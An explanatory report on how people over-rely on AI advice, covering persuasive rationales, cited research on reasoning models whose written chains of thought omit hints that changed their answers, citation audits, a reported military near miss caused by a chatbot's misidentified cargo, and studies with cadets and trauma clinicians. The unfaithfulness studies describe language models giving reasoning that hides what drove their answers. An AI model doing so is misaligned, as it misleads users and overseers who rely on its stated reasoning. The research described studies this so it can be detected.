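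A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Compared with recommendations alone, adding rationales made people follow the AI more, particularly when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. People seemed to agree more because the rationales were persuasively worded and consistent across the criteria, although a model that starts from a wrong judgement can easily repeat it under each criterion.

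Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers' 2026 version compares the evaluators' choices with those of an independent expert panel. Rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person correctly refuses a wrong recommendation. The researchers attribute these effects to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

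The panel's opinion is a reasonable but uncertain standard, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded. In the 2025 conference version, evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without any, but in the 2026 version, only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions. In both versions, the rationales increased compliance without improving judgement.

Wrong rejections may be particularly hard to catch. One serious flaw is enough to reject a proposal, so an explanation that names one can seem conclusive, whereas approval requires the evaluator to check everything else. Danry and colleagues' explanations also had a larger effect when they discredited true headlines than when they supported false ones, although this may only be because high initial ratings left more room for a drop. A tool on a ship or in a cockpit could mislead a crew in a similar way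 by giving a tidy reason to rule out a cause or ignore a warning.

Close attention to the AI's advice did not always protect the evaluators. In the first version of the study, evaluators who clicked more while considering an objective reason for failure were more likely to override it, though the clicking may have resulted from doubt as much as caused it. Boussioux said in an interview in the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined the suggestions more critically but still agreed with most of them. Such agreement is fine when the AI is right, but an expert who looks only at the reason supplied may miss the facts it leaves out.

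*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw no AI reasoning, a brief account or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust but reduced their use of knowledge that only they had. For a crew, such knowledge might be the smell of hot rubber near the pump or a strange noise the day before, which the tool cannot take into account unless someone reports it.

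### Cognitive surrender

People who follow wrong advice may have weighed the reason and found it convincing, or they may hardly have thought about it. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that the second happens often. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but remains in charge of the reasoning.

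Three preregistered experiments tested the idea with 1,372 people. Participants attempted puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short rationale.

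| First experiment | No AI available | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| AI's answer followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Among people who asked, the agreement rate was therefore about 93% and the detection rate about 20%. These figures give a sensitivity d' of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −1.1. People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they had a strong tendency to accept both. People with AI access were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the model's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers.

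The 80% figure overstates how much harm the AI did, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Without AI, they solved fewer than half of the puzzles. Wrong AI answers reduced the overall score by about 14 percentage points, although people consulted the model on only 53% of those puzzles. If its presence made no difference on the other puzzles, consulting it lowered the score by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did so. In that case, people would have been right on their own about a third of the times they followed a wrong answer. The rest of the time, the AI would have confirmed a mistake or replaced it with another, as the language model in the flight simulator probably confirmed what the pilots already believed about flaps.

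Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure in their second experiment, and in the third they paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done. These changes raised or lowered overall scores, but wrong AI answers still reduced accuracy. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed its errors more often, and people who did better on a test of fluid intelligence followed them less often.

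Every answer from the model came with a rationale, so the experiments cannot show how much the rationale contributed. The records also show which answers people gave, but not how hard they thought. A person who reads a rationale carefully and finds it persuasive produces the same data as one who copies the answer at once. The high rate of following could therefore reflect either "surrender" or persuasion. These call for different remedies, since a better explanation cannot help someone who does not read it.

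### What the stated reasoning leaves out

So far, this report has treated the explanation as an argument to weigh. Many readers also take it as an account of how the tool reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues warn against this because the rationale may be a plausible story that fits the recommendation but has little to do with how the tool produced it.

To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established that explanations can omit what influenced the answer. In one test, they showed models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer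 was always (A). On the next question, the models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the models often adopted it. Across the kinds of influence tested, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the influence and instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong choice.

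Later models write out much longer reasoning before they answer, but it can still omit information that affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these models with several kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning included it on average 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not a reliable sign of completeness.

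Planted hints may exaggerate the problem, because researchers choose them to be easy to use and awkward to admit. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then reversed the question. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and justified each answer separately. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Consistent answers do not prove that the stated reasoning is complete, because the same unmentioned hint can influence a model every time.

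A crew can easily supply such a hint by accident. Suppose one ferry engineer types, "The cooler has fouled again. What load should we run?" The tool may diagnose a fouled cooler because the engineer suggested it, then give the slow rise in temperature as its reason. A second engineer who reads only the answer may think the tool and the colleague reached the same diagnosis independently, when the tool has only repeated the colleague's opinion. Asking what could cause a slow rise would remove that hint, although the maintenance log or an earlier message might contain others.

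The reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. If a tool mentions coolant pressure, engineers know which gauge to look at. Research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* suggests that explanations that make checking easier may reduce overreliance. But engineers can only check what the tool has written, and the ferry tool's explanation leaves out the low coolant pressure. To find it, the engineers have to ask what else could cause a slow rise and look for evidence of those causes.

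## Whether citations help people catch bad advice

A citation lets the ferry engineers find what the tool's explanation leaves out. If they open section 7.4 of the manual, they will see the sentence about low coolant pressure. But a citation can also make advice look well founded to someone who never checks it. Whether citations do more good than harm depends largely on how often they are sound and how often people check them.

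### Five kinds of poor sourcing

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, lists three questions to ask of a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether its date, authority and the cases it covers make it adequate for what the reader intends to do. The ferry tool could cite a source that fails any of these tests, or cite none.

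| Problem | Example on the ferry | What an engineer must do to catch it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | "Half load is safe for this engine", with no reference | Notice the gap, then find the rule without help | Seconds to notice, minutes to find the rule |
| Invented source | A reference to section 7.9, when chapter 7 ends at 7.6 | Look for the section | Under 30 seconds |
| Real source that does not say it | Section 7.4, cited for the claim that the engine can run at half load for an hour, when it gives no time limit | Read the whole section | One to two minutes |
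| Outdated edition | A rule from the 2019 manual, which the 2024 edition replaced | Check the edition, then read the new rule | Two to three minutes |
| Weak source presented as a strong one | "The manufacturer advises half load", based on another owner's post on the manufacturer's forum | Find out who wrote it and on what basis | Several minutes, if it is possible on board at all |

The times are estimates for an engineer who has the current manual within reach. The engineer can catch an invented source fairly quickly because the search for it fails. A real source that does not support the claim takes longer to catch because the engineer has to find it and then read it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reproduces an example from a court filing that cites a real case, with the correct reference, for a quotation that does not appear in the judges' opinion.

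A citation can also mislead when the source supports the claim but a different rule applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a US court rule that allows 30 days for an appeal. A tool that cites the rule for that limit is citing it correctly, but another provision may apply, depending on who the parties are. The ferry tool makes a similar mistake with section 7.4.

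### How often citations fail

Software can find most dead or invented links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each web address a model had cited. If the page did not load, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there was no copy, the page had probably never existed. Across ten models and research agents, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were probably invented. When three models could run this check on their own answers, dead links fell below 1%.

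Looking up a citation seems to be a better way to check it than asking another model. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which 13 language models had to identify which of 100 bibliographic entries were invalid. Half were, and the models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The only model above 50% caught every invalid entry but also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

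It is harder to check whether a source supports a claim, and citations fail most often on this point. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links. Software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the sentences passed the factual check. A reader who checks only that the page is on topic would therefore miss many of these errors.

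The problem got worse when the models could do more research. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of sentences that passed fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant. The method may overstate the failures somewhat because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, some of which the citation may not have been meant to cover.

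Rates also depend on whether researchers count whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The first figure is higher partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each response makes ten statements, and each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, about 65% of responses will fail.

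Both audits covered sources on the open web. A crew's tool would more likely search a small set of approved manuals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system closer to this in *Verifiable by Construction*. They put 222 clinical questions to 14 models, along with relevant sections from four medical guidelines. The models had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation.

In the audit, software first split each answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim. The software then checked that each claim had a citation and that the quotation appeared in the cited section. Finally, the language model used only the question, the claim and its quotation to judge whether the quotation supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts,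 and their labels matched those verdicts about as closely as they matched each other.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% fully supported. Most of the claims that fell short added details missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, citing a quotation that gave the dose but not the week. Less often, a model turned "should" into "must" or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone.

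Most of these gaps came from poor quoting. When the researchers had a model search the rest of the guideline sections for the missing support, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. But a reader who sees only the quotation cannot tell whether a detail missing from it appears elsewhere in the guideline or the model made it up.

The ferry tool would pass this audit if it quoted the first sentence of section 7.4. The quotation would be genuine and would fully support the claim that a slow rise calls for half load, and the final judge would not see the next sentence.

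Audits are more reliable at detecting a failure than at classifying it. *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, compared an automatic checker with two people trained in law. They often agreed that a claim lacked support, but they chose the same label out of four only 45.8% of the time.

### What a citation does to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 adults, a sample representative of the US population, answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some people also saw references, which were valid in some cases and broken or invented in others. References raised trust, and invalid ones raised it as much as valid ones. The study measured trust with a questionnaire and used answers from a working search engine, so it shows that bad references make people trust an answer more, but not how often they lead people to accept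 a wrong one.

People notice some bad references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did, and random citations raised it less than relevant ones.

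Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even counting times when they just held the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. They trusted answers less when they had checked the citations, possibly because checking exposed problems or because they checked answers they already doubted. When the citations were random and participants checked them, they trusted the answers about as much as other participants trusted answers with no citations.

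In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said they judged an answer by the reliability of the sources it listed, and that checking the references gave them a sense of security. But a reliable source may not support the claim it is cited for, so a glance at the list is not enough to catch bad advice.

### Links that people can follow

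In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The researchers prepared the answers in advance, so a question could have the same explanation with or without sources. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

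| What came with the answer | Agreement rate (right answers accepted) | Detection rate (wrong answers rejected) | Sensitivity d' | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations and sources had different effects on sensitivity and the criterion, both calculated here from the averages. Explanations mainly made people readier to accept any answer. Sources made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but sensitivity rose only from below zero to slightly above it. It started below zero because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers were tempting.

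Sources helped most when there was no explanation. With both sources and an explanation, people rejected only slightly more wrong answers than they did with neither. The explanation may have made them feel they already knew enough. They were somewhat less likely to open a source link when they had an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. People who opened a source rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them, so they still missed most of them. They also took about twice as long, 2.11 minutes per question instead of 1.08. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more suspicious to begin with.

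In an earlier, smaller part of the study, sixteen people thought aloud while working with ChatGPT. One asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant believed the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking the sources.

Participants also treated the mere presence of sources as a sign of quality. In written comments, 45 people said they rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked pages, and another 29 said they rejected answers that had no links. Checking only for links requires no reading, but it leads people to reject correct answers that lack a source and doesn't help them catch wrong answers that have one.

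Contradictions within an explanation helped some people reject wrong answers without clicking anything. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30.3% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 16.7% of those with consistent ones. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding that faulty logic can weaken a deceptive explanation. But people still accepted about 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, and those answers came from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

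### Evidence on the same screen

People behaved very differently when they could open the sources without leaving the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people recruited online evaluate an AI fact-checker. Each person saw eight claims. Each claim came with the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

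One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate the energy spent on building it. The AI rated this false with 31% certainty. According to one of the documents, the claim came from a misquotation. The original passage was describing poorly placed windmills, and it added that a windmill at a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. Like the ferry tool's citation, the misquotation left out the part that changed the conclusion.

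The researchers divided participants into three groups. One saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both explanations referred to specific parts of the documents. A control group saw only the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

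| Group | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts rejected | People who opened both documents every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 60.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 67.9% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 64.5% | 83% |

Sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups, and the differences in reliance between them were small enough to be due to chance. People correctly used a right verdict or rejected a wrong one about 69% of the time. The explanations did not increase overreliance, whereas those in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to the evidence make flaws easier to spot, and some participants wrote that they caught errors this way.

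All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But those who had an explanation were less likely to open every document. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less.

The stated certainty misled people. They used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had made both equally likely to be right. Participants also judged the documents partly by appearance. The researchers had removed the publishers' names, and some people took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

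The study does not prove that the documents caused the higher detection rate, because every group could open them. Its 64% average is also not directly comparable with the rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the questions were chosen to be difficult and participants had to commit to an answer. Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research without penalty, which counts as detection but not as recovery. On the ferry, the engine's condition may not allow time for more research.

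### When there are only seconds to read

In the experiments, sources helped people reject wrong answers when the sources were accurate and people read them. People read them far more often when the text was one click away on the same screen. Citations mainly made answers seem more credible when people had to follow a link, already trusted the tool or felt that the explanation was enough. A crew member with only seconds to read is closer to that situation, even if the link leads to a good document.

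Both reliance experiments also tested citations under conditions that made them more likely to help. Kim and colleagues' sources were mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could often find a conflict with the wrong answer. A tool that selects passages by their similarity to the question may instead show one that seems to confirm its mistake. Neither experiment tested what people do when they open a source and find a genuine but incomplete quotation in support of bad advice.

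In Kim and colleagues' study, people who opened a source spent an extra minute, which may be too long for the ferry engineers. Section 7.4 is short enough to display in full beside the recommendation. The engineers could read its two sentences in perhaps ten seconds, and the second is an instruction to look at the pressure gauge. If the screen showed only the first, reading it would probably make them more confident in the wrong action. The software could also confirm that the section exists and comes from the current edition before showing the advice, which would leave the engineers with two fewer checks.

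If the engineers have no time to read the cited passage, the citation alone should not make them more confident, because a tool that cites a source for every recommendation also does so for the wrong ones. They would do better to spend their few seconds checking the pressure gauge than the manual, provided they know to look at the gauge.

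## A false intelligence report and a test with officer cadets

The ferry engineers know their advice comes from a tool and can open the source it cites. Someone who receives the same advice second- or third-hand may not know that a tool was involved. This seems to have happened in the US military in spring 2026, when forces prepared to board a ship because of a claim that began with a chatbot.

### What CNN reported

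Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

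The story relies on four anonymous sources, who did not all confirm every part of it. In the passage of CNN's text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with a third source, said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have responded.

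No official has publicly confirmed the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

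CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (ynet, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Nobody has published the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or any sources it cited. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the error. The chatbot may have given a persuasive explanation, a citation with one of the faults described earlier, or no reason.

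### From the chatbot to the planners

The second column of the table follows CNN's four-step account. The last two columns are inferences about what can be lost in a process like this and who could still catch the error.

| Step | What happened | Evidence of origin that could disappear | Who could still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | Which statements came from a record and which the model inferred | The analyst, by opening the records |
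| Analyst | The analyst accepted the finding | The wording of the question, any doubts in the answer, and what the analyst checked | A colleague who could see the conversation and the manifest |
| Intelligence report | The analyst used AI again to put the finding in the standard format, then circulated it | The chatbot's part in the identification | A reviewer who asked for the underlying intelligence |
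| Planners | They treated the claim as sound and prepared to board | The fact that everything depended on one analyst's query | Officials who traced the claim back to its source |

Small changes in wording can cause most of the harm. In an invented version, the ship's manifest lists "industrial pumps". The chatbot writes that such pumps may be suitable for enriching uranium. The analyst notes that the cargo probably includes enrichment pumps. The finished report states that the ship is carrying nuclear weapons components. Nobody has lied, and each sentence resembles the one before it, but a possibility has become a fact. A planner who receives only the last sentence cannot tell that the only recorded fact was a shipment of pumps.

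The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other" report. Before language models, writing a document in the standard format took time and skill, so the format was reasonable evidence that a trained person had spent time on the intelligence. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds from an unchecked claim. The format is then much weaker evidence of the work behind a report, but readers have no reason to notice the change.

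Officials learned of the chatbot only when they investigated the report, so the text probably did not mention it, or mentioned it where few people would see it. Keating contrasts such cases with that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov knew that a machine had raised the alarm, whereas a planner who thinks a human analyst identified a cargo has no reason to ask what a chatbot might have got wrong.

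Reading the finished report more closely might not have helped, since a false claim can be clear, consistent and properly laid out. Someone had to go back to the intelligence about the cargo. The analyst could have done this most easily, because the manifest information was at hand and no operation was under way. Once planes were in the air, checking the claim meant questioning a document that others had already acted on.

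One claim can also look like several as it circulates. If two offices repeat an intelligence report without naming it, a third may count them as two confirmations. The two offices would not be independent, because both relied on the same report, just as the pilots and the language model shared a mistaken rule about flaps. CNN's sources did not describe this happening with the ship, but the news coverage is a harmless example, since many outlets carried the story within days and all of them relied on CNN's four sources.

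Some details changed as other outlets repeated CNN's story. CNN wrote that a Special Operations Command analyst put the report together and officials found the error. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst from that command found that the report was AI-generated, which makes it seem that the person who made the mistake also caught it. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the command's Pacific branch, whereas ynet says the analyst was working with information from that branch. Readers can correct these differences by checking CNN's original, which is public, but military planners can correct a report in the same way only if they can trace its claims to their sources.

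According to Schuler, CNN found that the military has no single standard for verifying what an AI produces, and that different organisations within it use different systems and safety procedures. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

### Bad intelligence before AI

Intelligence work failed in similar ways long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who did not question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was.

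Outdated records can cause similar errors, whether or not an AI reads them. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises Central Command's preliminary assessment that intelligence maps did not show that a former military site had become a school. Sources in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) blamed people, although AI's role remains disputed. Keating writes that Palantir, whose Maven system helped coordinate that day's strikes, has since changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

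These cases show that removing the chatbot would not remove the problem, though the chatbot may still have made a difference. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident, with "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". An analyst who combines sources by hand usually knows which one supplied the crucial detail, but an analyst who receives a finished answer may not. AI can also increase the number of unsupported claims written up in the standard format, since each takes less work.

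A single near miss is not enough to determine how large these effects are, and nobody has published the rates of false reports among analysts who use chatbots and those who don't. It is also weak evidence of how often officials catch such errors, because uncaught errors aren't counted. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. That may describe the analyst, but it fits the planners less well because they may have thought they were relying on a person.

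### Cadets, the public and an aircraft to identify

Researchers can more easily study whether military training protects people from wrong AI advice when those people receive the advice directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

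Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the image obscured. They gave a first answer, then usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

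Kahn and colleagues measured reliance on wrong advice only in the five easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the image.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, as a share of trials where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
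| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets therefore switched to wrong AI answers less than half as often as the other group. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures make both groups look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because the total number of trials used to calculate them includes trials in which the AI was right. The adjusted estimates are closer to the rate at which wrong advice changed people's minds, but they still leave out anyone who first chose the wrong answer and then had the AI confirm it.

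Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were better calibrated, not simply more suspicious of AI. The cadets and the public had almost the same average trust in AI, and the cadets were more enthusiastic about its benefits. But the cadets worried more about its dangers and were less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than people. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The public barely responded to either description.

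In this experiment, the adviser described as "extensively tested" was wrong as often as the other. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the cadets were responding to a stated sign of reliability, which is different from recognising which recommendations were wrong. The standard format of an intelligence report is also a sign of reliability, and it could mislead a careful officer for the same reason.

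A further difficulty is that the cadets may simply have been less willing to change their minds, which in signal detection theory would be a stricter criterion rather than greater sensitivity. Such unwillingness can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

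The researchers measured how often people rejected correct AI advice: 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But these figures appear to include trials in which people had no reason to switch. The AI should have been right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted 229 rejections, which would be almost nine in ten of those roughly 258 trials. Since cadets got 77% right in practice, they probably kept their answer in most of these cases because the AI agreed with it. So we can't conclude from the similar percentages that the two groups were equally open to correction.

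The groups also differed in ways besides military training. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two options would produce, so some may not have understood the task or tried hard. The cadets were 72% male, against 43% of the public, and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. The gap also remained after they adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. They could not adjust for the year, because each group took part in only one. AI background did not predict mistakes, so there is little support for the idea that AI lessons made the difference. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

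### What a survey task can show about an operation

A survey like this can show whether advice changed a person's answer, but it cannot reproduce the pressure of an operation. Participants had only seconds to look at each aircraft, but they worked alone, with no commander waiting and no planes in the air, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Trials with working teams, such as the US Air Force's with battle-management crews, can come closer to operational conditions.

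The errors were also unusually frequent, and people who see a tool fail half the time have many reminders to be careful. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets might be worse at catching the errors of a tool that was right 98 times in 100. The adviser in the experiment also gave no reasons, so the results do not show whether cadets would resist a persuasive explanation.

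The cadets' position was closer to the analyst's than to the planners'. They knew whether an AI was advising them, and they could compare its answer with an image and a guide. The planners had only a report about a cargo they could not see. Telling the planners that an AI had identified the cargo might not have been enough to make them wait, because the cadets followed AI and human advisers about equally often. A note that nobody had checked the identification against the manifest would have given the planners a specific reason to wait.

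## Emergency care and the effect of time pressure

Unlike the military planners, who could postpone their operation while someone checked the cargo, a trauma team with a badly injured child often cannot wait, because the patient may get worse. Researchers have tested how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice and how time pressure affects people who use AI, but rarely both at once.

### Trauma decisions against the clock

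Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came close to combining the two. They gave 35 medical providers, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, 12 simulated cases based on the records of real injured children. Participants heard a spoken report of about a minute and a half, first from the ambulance crew and then from the person examining the patient. They had to decide within 30 seconds of the end of the report whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether the patient needed brain surgery. The team chose borderline cases, in which advice could make a difference.

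The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. In three cases, participants had no AI. In three others, a screen collected the findings as the speaker reported them and flagged the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same screen also showed an estimated risk and a recommendation for or against each treatment after the report ended. Nine of the 12 recommendations were right.

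Participants made the right decision about 56% of the time without AI and about 65% of the time with information and a recommendation, a significant improvement. Information alone did not improve decisions significantly, but its results also did not differ significantly from those with a recommendation added. The recommendations cannot account for the whole improvement, because participants settled most answers while the report was still playing. Of those early answers, 64% were right in the cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% in the information-only cases, although the screens had looked the same up to that point. Some people later corrected a wrong early answer, which explains a little of the gap, and chance or easier cases may explain the rest.

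| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Participant moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| It appeared, and the final answer was right | 132 | 36 |
| It appeared, and the final answer was wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Participant ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

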